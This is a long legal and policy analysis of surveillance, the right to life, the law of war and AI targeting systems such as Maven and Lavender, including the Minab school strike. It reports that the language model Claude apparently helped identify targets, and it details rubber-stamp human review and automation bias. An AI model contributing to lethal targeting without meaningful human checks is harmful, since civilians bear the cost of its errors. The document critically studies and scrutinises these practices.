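Without a warning, the monthly search is disproportionate on the evidence the agency has. The model would flag about 20,000 innocent people each month. Over a year, that would be the same 20,000 people if it repeated its mistakes, or nearly 240,000 if its mistakes were independent from month to month. Checking the flags would take about 70 analysts working full-time.

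The best argument for the search is that it could find 180 plotters. If half of them would otherwise each kill one person, the search would save 90 lives, and many people would let an analyst read their messages for half an hour in return. If the agency could prove those figures and had no other way to find the plotters, the search would be hard to condemn. But the figures are the agency's own estimates, and on the same estimates it could find half of the 180 by searching only the contacts of known suspects. Searching everyone would therefore add only 90 unproven finds, while opening some 20,000 files in each run and permanently monitoring the whole population. The state bears the burden of proof, and the agency has not met it.

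Better evidence could change part of this assessment. If independent tests confirmed a false positive rate of 0.001% with no loss of detection, and the agency deleted unflagged messages at once, each run would flag about 200 innocent people, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. Almost all the remaining harm would come from the automated scanning of everyone's messages. A court following *Bridges* might well call that harm negligible for each person and allow the search, but one applying the German police standard would still refuse because there is no identifiable danger.

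The German approach is better for a permanent system. The agency would miss plots that gave no earlier sign, but staff could still build the model, test it on volunteers' messages and keep it ready for when an informant calls.

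## Which rules govern killing: human rights law and the law of war

If the invented agency identifies a plotter, the reasons that justified reading his messages do not by themselves justify killing him, because the right to life has far narrower exceptions than the right to privacy. The law of war (also called international humanitarian law), however, lets soldiers kill enemy fighters even when they pose no immediate danger. Whether the state may kill the plotter therefore depends largely on whether there is an armed conflict.

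Lawyers usually start from a 1995 definition by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which an armed conflict exists when states use force against each other, or when a government and an organised armed group fight over a sustained period. Isolated terrorist attacks do not normally meet that definition, and a government cannot change this by declaring a war on terror, so two hundred plotters scattered among 20 million people would usually be a matter for the police.

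### Outside armed conflict: *McCann*

Outside armed conflict, police and soldiers must meet the absolute necessity test in Article 2 of the European Convention. The leading case is *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995).

In March 1988, the British authorities expected three members of the IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar. The authorities brought in soldiers from the SAS, an army special forces unit, to help arrest the suspects. Officers told the soldiers that a car bomb was in place and that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button. When the suspects made what looked like threatening movements, the soldiers shot all three dead at close range. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, although the group had explosives in Spain.

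The European Court of Human Rights did not blame the soldiers. Force based on an honest belief, held for good reasons at the time, can be justified even if the belief turns out to be wrong (paragraph 200). But the judges also examined whether the authorities had planned the operation "so as to minimise, to the greatest extent possible, recourse to lethal force" (paragraph 194). They found, by ten votes to nine, that the authorities had not done so.

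The majority made three criticisms. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar, although they had photographs of them and an arrest team near the border. They had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence. And the soldiers had automatically shot to kill. One soldier had reported a suspected car bomb because the car's aerial looked out of place, but he was not an expert in explosives or radio communications. When his report was passed on, the soldiers who fired were told that there was definitely a bomb.

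The nine dissenting judges accused the majority of judging with hindsight. Only the suspects knew what they were planning, and a large bomb in the centre of Gibraltar could have been devastating. That is a fair reply to the criticism about the border, where the authorities had to choose between two risks, but not to the criticism about the aerial, because the authorities knew at the time that they had only a suspicion. An agency would make the same mistake if it gave armed officers the name of someone its model had flagged without telling them that most such flags are wrong.

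*General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 guide to the right to life under the Covenant, cites *McCann* for the duty to plan operations carefully and also applies that duty to soldiers on policing missions (paragraph 13). It is stricter about escapes than the wording of Article 2 of the European Convention, because it rules out lethal force against an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent threat to others (paragraph 12).

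### In armed conflict: distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the law of war, an attack must pass three main tests. Their fullest treaty version is in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, and they also bind states as customary law. The European Court of Human Rights applied them in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), a case about Russia's attacks on Ukraine since 2014 and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

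Under the principle of distinction, soldiers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may target civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. If they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

MH17 shows how an attacker can breach the principle of distinction without meaning to kill civilians. In July 2014, a missile from a Russian Buk-TELAR launcher brought down the airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The launcher normally works with a separate radar and other vehicles. On its own, it could recognise only its own side's military aircraft and classified every other aircraft as a foe. The judges thought the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military plane. They held that using the launcher alone, without any other reliable way to identify targets, violated distinction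 (paragraph 459). They did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake would also violate it, because Russia had offered no evidence that anyone had checked the target.

Under the rule of proportionality in attack, soldiers may not attack a military target if they expect the civilian harm to be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No treaty gives a ratio, and the test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how many people died. In March 2022, Russian forces bombed a theatre in Mariupol where several hundred civilians were sheltering. Someone had written "children" on the ground outside in letters large enough to see in satellite images. A UN commission of inquiry found no significant military presence there, and concluded that a few soldiers in the building could not have made the attack proportionate.

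Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The same commission examined the bombing of a school in Chernihiv where Ukrainian volunteer forces sometimes gathered. By one estimate, up to 200 people were sheltering inside, and the commission thought a proper check would have revealed them.

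The duty to take precautions resembles the least-intrusive-means test in human rights law but protects only civilians. According to Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, military AI systems put the three tests under strain.

### The two meanings of proportionality

Proportionality tests weigh different things in human rights law and the law of war. Suppose an army has been fighting an organised armed group for a year. The group's chief bomb-maker is spending the night in a farmhouse, far from the fighting, in an area the army controls. His next bomb will not be ready for weeks. A missile would kill him and probably the farmer who owns the house. Soldiers could surround the house and arrest him at little risk to themselves.

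| | Proportionality in human rights law | Proportionality in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit that counts | Protecting people from unlawful violence | The military advantage of losing the group its bomb-maker |
| Harm that counts | The deaths of the bomb-maker and the farmer | The death of the farmer |
| Effect of the possible arrest | It makes the killing unnecessary | None on this test |
| Result | The strike fails | The strike probably passes |

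The strike would fail the human rights test even if the farmer were away, because the bomb-maker's life also counts and the state can protect the public without killing him. Under the law of war, the bomb-maker is a lawful target as a fighter in the group, so his death doesn't count as harm. The death of one civilian is probably not excessive when the army expects the strike to prevent a long series of bombings.

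The strike could still fail the precautions test. If the farmer leaves for market at six every morning and the bomb-maker sleeps until eight, the army must wait until the farmer has left, provided that waiting has no disadvantage for it. If the bomb-maker were staying in a block of flats and the missile would kill 60 residents, the strike would very likely fail both versions of the proportionality test.

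An official who calls a strike "proportionate" therefore has to state which test he applied, because a strike on the farmhouse could be proportionate under the law of war but not under human rights law.

### How the two bodies of law fit together

International courts and the UN Human Rights Committee now hold that human rights law still applies once fighting starts, rejecting governments' earlier argument that it gives way to the law of war. Paragraph 64 of the Committee's general comment states that the right to life continues to apply during hostilities. Killing that complies with the law of war is "in general, not arbitrary", and so does not usually violate the Covenant. Attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and failures to meet the requirements of precaution or proportionality do violate it.

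The UN Human Rights Committee chose that wording deliberately. An earlier draft referred to avoiding or minimising the collateral death of civilians. According to the Committee's record of the debate, its rapporteur, Yuval Shany, suggested referring instead to the law of war's principles of precaution and proportionality. In this area, the Committee uses the law of war's tests and does not add a stricter one.

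The European Convention is harder to reconcile with the law of war, because Article 2 lists the only purposes that can justify lethal force and defeating an enemy army is not among them. A soldier who shoots a sleeping enemy soldier generally complies with the law of war, but the killing is difficult to fit into that list. Article 15 allows a state to formally suspend its Article 2 duties in wartime for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war", but states rarely do this for operations abroad.

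In the 2025 case, the judges held that the law of war helps them interpret the Convention but never completely replaces it (paragraph 428). For MH17, they first asked whether the missile launch complied with the law of war. They found that it did not, so the two sets of rules did not conflict, and no purpose in Article 2 could justify the deaths. The judges then reviewed only those of Russia's other attacks that Ukraine said had broken the law of war. They expressly left open how to treat killings that comply with the law of war when a state has not suspended its duties under the Convention (paragraph 747).

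Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, regards this as the question the Court still has to address. *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014) is a precedent for a lenient answer. British troops had detained a man in Iraq, and the Court read the right to liberty in the light of the law of war although Britain had not suspended that right. The Human Rights Law Centre, a research centre that intervened in the 2025 case, proposed a similar approach to killing, under which a lawful attack on a combatant would not in principle violate Article 2 but any death from an unlawful attack would. The Court will probably adopt something like this for wars between states, since the alternative would make almost every battlefield death a human rights violation.

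It is harder to predict which rules will apply to conflicts within a state. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), about the bombing of a Chechen village, the Court applied the ordinary Article 2 standard because Russia had neither declared an emergency nor suspended its duties. According to Nakashidze, the Court has used the principles of the law of war only implicitly in such cases. A government that bombs rebels on its own territory may therefore face a stricter test before the Court than one that bombs a foreign army.

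The law is also unsettled on whether soldiers fighting an illegal war can kill lawfully. The UN Human Rights Committee states in paragraph 70 of its general comment that aggression resulting in deaths automatically violates the Covenant. On a broad reading, this would include the deaths of enemy soldiers whom the aggressor's troops killed in ordinary combat. The Human Rights Law Centre urged the Strasbourg judges not to follow this approach, because it would require them to decide who had started each war. The judges did not address the issue, as neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands had raised it.

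### Whether the Convention reaches the battlefield

A victim can succeed at the European Court of Human Rights only if he was within the state's jurisdiction, which for attacks abroad is often the main dispute. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court held that Russia had no jurisdiction over its military operations during the five days of fighting in Georgia in August 2008. The judges reasoned that when armies are fighting for control of an area "in a context of chaos", neither controls the area or the people in it. The blog Strasbourg Observers described the criticism of this judgment as wide and wise, because the judgment left conduct on the battlefield outside human rights law.

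In 2025, the judges reached the opposite result for Russia's attacks on Ukraine between 2014 and September 2022. Russia had planned the attacks over years to take control of territory, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos" (paragraph 361). People affected by the attacks were therefore within Russia's jurisdiction, even in places its troops never held.

A 2025 JURIST commentary, *Dismantling the Chaos Exception*, treats this as the judgment's most important innovation. But "dismantling" is too strong, because the judges distinguished the 2021 case without overruling it. They also restated *Banković*, a 2001 decision where the Court found no jurisdiction over a single NATO airstrike in Yugoslavia. A government that kills one person abroad with a drone could still argue that the Convention doesn't apply.

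Two judgments from October 2025, both listed in the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026), suggest that the change has limits. In one, the Court rejected 21 Iraqis' complaints of ill-treatment after a 2004 search operation near Basra in which Danish troops took part, because the Iraqis had not been within Denmark's jurisdiction. In the other, it found that Russia had breached its duty to investigate the death of Stanislaus Storimans, a photojournalist killed on the last day of the 2008 fighting in Georgia. A state may therefore have to investigate a death even when the Court will not rule on the attack itself.

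The UN Human Rights Committee takes the broader view that a state is responsible towards anyone abroad whose right to life is affected by its military activities "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner" (paragraph 63). That would cover a single drone strike, but the United States rejects this reading, as it does for surveillance.

Where the Court does have jurisdiction, a state has to explain its conduct. Because there was strong evidence of unlawful attacks, the judges put the burden on Russia to show that it had complied with the law of war. It could have produced its targeting decisions, its reasons for choosing particular weapons and its records of precautions (paragraph 757). The judges noted that a 2023 rule on highly sensitive documents would have protected any secrets. Russia produced nothing, and the judges accepted the findings of outside investigators.

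### Must soldiers capture an enemy if they can?

The bomb-maker in the farmhouse is a lawful target, and the army could easily arrest him. Some lawyers think it must arrest him rather than kill him, but this is one of the most disputed questions in the law of war.

In 2006, the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected members of armed groups in the West Bank and Gaza. The judges neither banned the policy nor approved it in general. Aharon Barak, who wrote the lead judgment, treated the suspects as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. He held that even then the army may not kill a suspect if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest and trial. He based this rule on the proportionality principle in Israeli domestic law. He accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for the soldiers, and thought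 it was most realistic in occupied territory that the army controls.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, took a similar position in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities. It advised that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. One of its examples was an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who phones targeting information to one side's forces. If the opposing side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to capture him without extra risk. The ICRC accepted that its advice would make little difference in a large battle between organised armies.

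Many military lawyers objected. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer whom the ICRC had consulted, argued in 2010 that this part of the guidance had no basis in treaties or state practice, and that its drafters had applied a policing standard to war. Several of the experts asked the ICRC to remove their names, and it published the guidance without a list of participants. Critics also doubted that soldiers could judge in a few seconds whether capture was feasible. They added that fighters can already protect themselves by surrendering, because the law forbids attacking anyone who has clearly surrendered.

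The objectors have the better reading of the general law. The treaties forbid attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but they do not require soldiers to attempt capture first. The Israeli ruling rested largely on domestic law, and the ICRC's guidance is not binding. But the right to surrender is of little use to someone killed by a missile in his sleep, and the argument about split-second decisions does not apply to an operation that officers have planned for days.

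The UN Human Rights Committee takes a middle course, saying that states should generally disclose "whether less harmful alternatives were considered" when they attack someone with lethal force (paragraph 64). This requirement resembles the procedural version of Strasbourg's least-intrusive-means test. It is a sensible minimum for planned strikes, since an army that watches someone for a week before attacking has time to record why it did not arrest him.

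The case for a duty to capture is strongest where the state firmly controls the area, because arrest is an ordinary option there and the operation looks more like policing than combat. It is weakest at the front line, where several soldiers could die trying to arrest an enemy.

### A guide to which test applies

Which test applies depends on the place, the person and the kind of operation. Soldiers may have to switch between human rights law and the law of war on the same day. For example, an armed robber holding hostages in a war zone is a civilian, so soldiers may not attack him as an enemy, but they may use lethal force if it is absolutely necessary to save the hostages.

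| Where the strike happens | Who the target is | Which test applies |
|---|---|---|
| At home, with no armed conflict | Anyone | Absolute necessity, with an operation planned to minimise lethal force |
| Abroad, with no armed conflict | Anyone | The Covenant's strict necessity test, on the Committee's view; Strasbourg may lack jurisdiction |
| In an area of active fighting | An enemy fighter | Distinction, proportionality in attack and precautions |
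| In an area of active fighting | A civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | The same three tests, but only while he takes part; Israeli law adds a duty to arrest him if possible |
| In an area of active fighting | Any other civilian | Soldiers may not target him |
| In an area the state firmly controls during a conflict | A suspected fighter | Disputed: the law of war may allow the strike, while human rights law points towards arrest |

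The bomb-maker falls into the last row. An army that wanted to avoid the dispute would arrest him.

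## Judging AI systems that select people or places for attack

The army in the farmhouse example knew exactly who was sleeping there. In a real war an army has to work that out, and several armies now use AI to help. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a human who formally decides. An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone approving the particular target. The law of war has no separate rules for either, so distinction, proportionality in attack and precautions apply in full to both.

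### From data to strike

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, an attack can pass through these steps:

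1. The system collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the screen. Analysts can confirm or reject the label.
3. A language model answers questions about the data, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action.
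4. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

At the second step, a system that looks for people instead learns what known fighters have in common and scores everyone else by how closely they match those traits.

Each legal test applies at a different point:

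| Point in the process | What the army must be able to answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Is the information current, and does a second source confirm it? | Precautions |
| Label or score | Is this person a fighter, or this building a military objective, or does it only resemble one? | Distinction |
| Weapon and timing | Would another weapon or another hour endanger fewer civilians? | Precautions |
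| Approval | How many civilians will the strike probably kill, and for what advantage? | Proportionality in attack |
| Until impact | Has anything shown that the target is civilian, so that the army must call off the strike? | Precautions |

The ranking factors that CSIS lists all concern speed and logistics. The same screen can show where civilians live, so an officer may have the information to choose the less harmful weapon, but the software may rank the faster one first.

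### Lavender

The most detailed account of a system that lists people for attack is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024. It describes how the Israeli army chose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Abraham's sources were anonymous intelligence officers.

According to Fortune (2024), the officers said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data that included their social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point, its list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people.

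The officers put the error rate at about 10%. In an extract in Longreads (2024), Abraham reported that early in the war the army had let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. One source said the human role was often a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

The army replied that the software's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Fortune could not verify the officers' claims. But the two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves the strike has formally made the decision, so the dispute is over whether he had any basis for it.

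If the 10% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people should not have been on it. The true number could be higher, because it depends on what the army counted as an error. The officers said that the training data included some civil defence workers. These workers rescue people from bombed buildings and are civilians under the law of war, whoever pays their wages. A model trained on this data would tend to give other rescue workers high scores, and a test that used the same labels would record those scores as correct.

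### American forces in 2026

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran, which it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 people were using the system by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

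Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could turn processes that once took hours or days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, but reports differ on what Claude contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with other software to identify points of interest, whereas The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces also allegedly used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026.

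On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard Corps. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

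The school stood on land that once belonged to the military base, and American databases still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main database. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets, and that the specialists who assess civilian harm never looked at the site. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts.

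In March, officials told The New York Times that human error, rather than new technology, had probably caused the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. By September, however, Pentagon investigators were pointing to excessive reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

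These accounts fit together quite well. People failed to update the record, the software passed it on, and some of those who might have checked it thought the software had already done so. Each group had a reason to think the check was somebody else's job. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November.

AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission made a similar finding about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians, for which Central Command denies responsibility. The mission's findings are not binding, and the US government had not answered its requests for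 information.

The clearest legal failure at Minab was inadequate precautions. A mistaken strike is not usually a war crime, which requires a guilty state of mind, but it can still breach the duty to do everything feasible to check the target. Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* (2026) argued that American forces had breached this duty. Checking was feasible because the target was a fixed building and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found dozens of photos of the pupils online and a local business listing for the school.

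### What human review catches

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 people for attack, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes and reject no fighters, they approve 950 people, of whom 50 are civilians. The review reduces the error rate from 10% to about 5%.

A reviewer who only checks that the target is a man would probably catch fewer than half of the system's mistakes. This check would reveal a mistake if the system had marked a woman, or perhaps if a phone had passed from one family member to another, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civilian.

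The average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Imagine that 500 of the 1,000 recommendations are fixed military sites, such as radar stations, and the system is right about 99% of them. If it is right 90% of the time overall, it is right about only 81% of the other 500, who are people, and 95 of the 100 mistakes are about people. A commander who hears "90%" and trusts each recommendation equally will review the radar stations too much and the people far too little.

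Review helps only if the reviewer can see something the software did not use. Adding reviewers does not help if they all check the same outdated record. At Minab, a careful officer who opened the main database would have found the site listed as a Guard facility, just as Maven had. Semafor argued in the officers' defence that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared old and new satellite photos.

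People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" (quoted in Klare). The bias is likely to get worse as a system improves, because an officer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row will find it hard to examine the next one properly.

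Better displays could help people spot a system's mistakes. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by Anneken, Burkart and colleagues at the German defence company Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer research institute, describes a hypothetical warning screen on a submarine. The software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian, so it refers the decision to the crew. A coloured overlay shows that a harpoon on deck pushed the classification towards "military", and a person can see that the vessel is a fishing boat. This method suits images, but it would be much less useful for a score that combines hundreds of details about someone's phone and friends, where no single detail looks wrong.

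### How much checking the law requires

Additional Protocol I sets no minimum review time or percentage threshold. Its presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt also covers buildings that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, so its rules bind them only where they are also customary law. Lawyers disagree about how far the presumption is customary law.

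The claim that 90% certainty leaves no real doubt might be reasonable about one person in a firefight, when an officer has seconds to decide, but it is a much weaker defence of a list of targets. A commander who approves 1,000 names knowing that one in ten is wrong can expect to kill about 100 civilians by mistake. He doesn't know which ones, but their deaths are a predictable result of the policy.

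The duty to take precautions makes the exact threshold less important, because the army is also judged on what else it could have found out. If another hour of surveillance would settle whether a man is a fighter, and waiting would lose nothing, the army has to wait, whether the system scores him 90 or 99. If he is about to fire a rocket, the army may have to act on what it knows.

Review time should depend on the evidence a reviewer needs. A minute may be enough for a radar station that is transmitting. For a man listed as a target because of his contacts, 20 seconds is too short. The reviewer should at least have a reason specific to him, recent information, confirmation from a source that did not feed into the system's score, and some idea of who else is in the building.

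Would proper checking be practical at the pace of the Iran war? For 1,000 recommendations in a day, with reviewers on 12-hour shifts, the staffing looks like this:

| Time for each target | Total hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 84 |

Eighty-four reviewers is not many for a large military. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the main targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. An army that has saved that much labour can't easily claim that it lacks the staff to spend an hour on each target. It may lack trained analysts who know the language and the area. That is a better excuse, but it is also a reason to approve fewer strikes. In a planned war, many of the first day's targets are fixed sites that staff can check months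 earlier.

### A harm estimate for every strike

Proportionality in attack compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the military advantage of that particular strike. A score for how likely someone is to be a fighter measures neither, so a person still has to estimate how many civilians are in or near the building to be struck, and judge what killing this fighter would achieve.

Armies sometimes simplify the proportionality assessment by setting a limit on civilian deaths per target. Abraham's sources said that early in the Gaza war the Israeli army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking fighter Lavender marked. The army said it assessed each target individually and did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm.

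A fixed limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would allow an attack that kills a fighter guarding a food store and 14 of his neighbours. It would also allow one that kills 14 bystanders and a fighter about to launch a rocket at a town, but it would forbid one that kills 16 civilians and the commander of a major offensive. The first strike is plainly excessive. The other two are at least arguably proportionate, and the third may well have the strongest justification.

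A limit on civilian deaths therefore cannot replace the proportionality judgement. It can still be a useful internal rule if it only adds a restriction. An army might require a general's approval for any strike likely to kill more than two civilians, provided that officers still assess the strikes below the limit. But officers may come to treat a limit as an allowance. If the limit is 15, for example, they may stop asking whether 14 deaths are too many.

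The calculation should also account for identification errors. Suppose each of the 950 approved strikes in the earlier example kills three bystanders, or 2,850 in total. Of these, 150 die in strikes on people who were not fighters, which bring no military advantage. An officer who knows that one approved name in 19 is wrong should count the expected advantage of each strike as slightly lower, and the expected civilian deaths as slightly higher, than if every name were correct.

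### Whether AI could reduce civilian harm

There is a serious case that AI could prevent some mistaken attacks. People make terrible mistakes in war without it, often because they are tired, frightened or short of information. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare this week's satellite image with last year's for every building on a list. A tool that did so would probably have detected the painted walls at Minab.

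AI could also give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that his staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. If software does the gathering, analysts could examine each target far more carefully or approve far more targets. The law of war favours more careful examination, but American commanders in Iran seem to have used most of the time saved to approve more targets.

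The evidence so far doesn't show that AI has made strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm had increased. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used it is still secret and the intensity of the fighting may have changed for other reasons.

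Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people in it.

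Accuracy figures are old or partial. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The models have improved a great deal since, but a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting still catches less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. Enemies will keep trying to fool newer systems.

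Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those mistakes faster. Militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, he said, so they don't get them. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards.

His remarks suggest that before an army could credibly say AI protects civilians, it would need tools built to look for signs of civilian life as well as targets. It would have to use some of the time saved for checking, and keep the specialists who know how to do it. After each strike it would have to find out who died and compare the error rate with that of strikes planned without AI, because otherwise neither the army nor its critics could know whether the software helps.

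Central Command has done part of this since Minab. With Palantir, it has made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, so a warning helps only if someone acts on it and fixes the record to keep the same building off the next list.

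### Reusing surveillance data for target lists

Systems that score people need data about a whole population, and the obvious source is existing state surveillance. Lavender's inputs reportedly included social media connections. According to The Conversation, a companion system called Where's Daddy? tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families. Governments can also use commercial data. US Special Operations Command, for example, reportedly bought location records collected through a Muslim prayer app.

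Reuse for targeting is a new interference and needs its own justification, for the same reasons as a new search of stored messages. The invented agency's model flags 20,180 people, of whom 180 are plotters. The list is poor but might be of some use to analysts. An army that treated it as a target list would kill 111 innocent people for every plotter. Even a far more accurate list would contain errors, and they would do much more harm in an attack than in an investigation. If a suspect gave his old phone to his brother, an analyst would waste an afternoon on the brother's messages, but a missile strike would kill the brother.

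An army can correctly reply that refusing to use surveillance data would make its attacks less accurate, and that the law of war requires it to use the information it reasonably has. Intercepted messages may show that a man left the group a year ago, or that there are children in the house. But the tracking that the Israeli army used to learn when a man was at home could also have shown when he was alone on the road. Under the duty to choose the least harmful time, an army should attack him on the road unless waiting would lose it a real military advantage.

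A sensible rule would let an army freely use surveillance data to clear people, or to confirm a target it had identified in some other way. It would require much more for using the data to generate names from a whole population, including a law that allows it and independent testing of the error rate. The intelligence agency would also have to know what an army or a foreign partner will do with the names before handing them over, since the Strasbourg Court's eight criteria for bulk interception include precautions for sharing material. Outside armed conflict, a list of people to attack cannot be lawful, because absolute necessity depends on what a person is doing at the time.

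### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN secretary-general urged them to agree on a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force by early December 2026. Shortly before the March 2026 negotiating session, states still disagreed about definitions, scope and whether they needed binding rules, according to Dorsey and colleagues. The United States has opposed new rules specific to military AI and regards such rules as a barrier to innovation.

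The draft text of December 2025 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under this definition, neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. A 20-second look at a name would be enough to exclude a system from the draft unless the negotiators define "intervention".

Some governments may prefer to avoid new rules for decision-support systems, because the systems are already in use and an attempt to regulate them could break up an already slow negotiation. They can also fairly argue that existing law covers these systems, because the officer who approves the strike has to comply with all three tests. But Dorsey and colleagues point out that governments have given these systems much less attention than autonomous weapons, though the known harm has come from decision-support systems.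 The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on the wider military use of AI in 2024 and 2025 but did not settle what should follow.

Dorsey and colleagues would also use Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which already requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Software that only recommends targets seems to belong under this review if it changes how an army chooses thousands of targets, though a state could argue that it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. A review before first use is the natural time to ask for error rates, separately for people and for buildings. It would also have to cover how staff use the software, because a tool that is lawful when they spend an hour checking a target may not be lawful when they spend 20 seconds.

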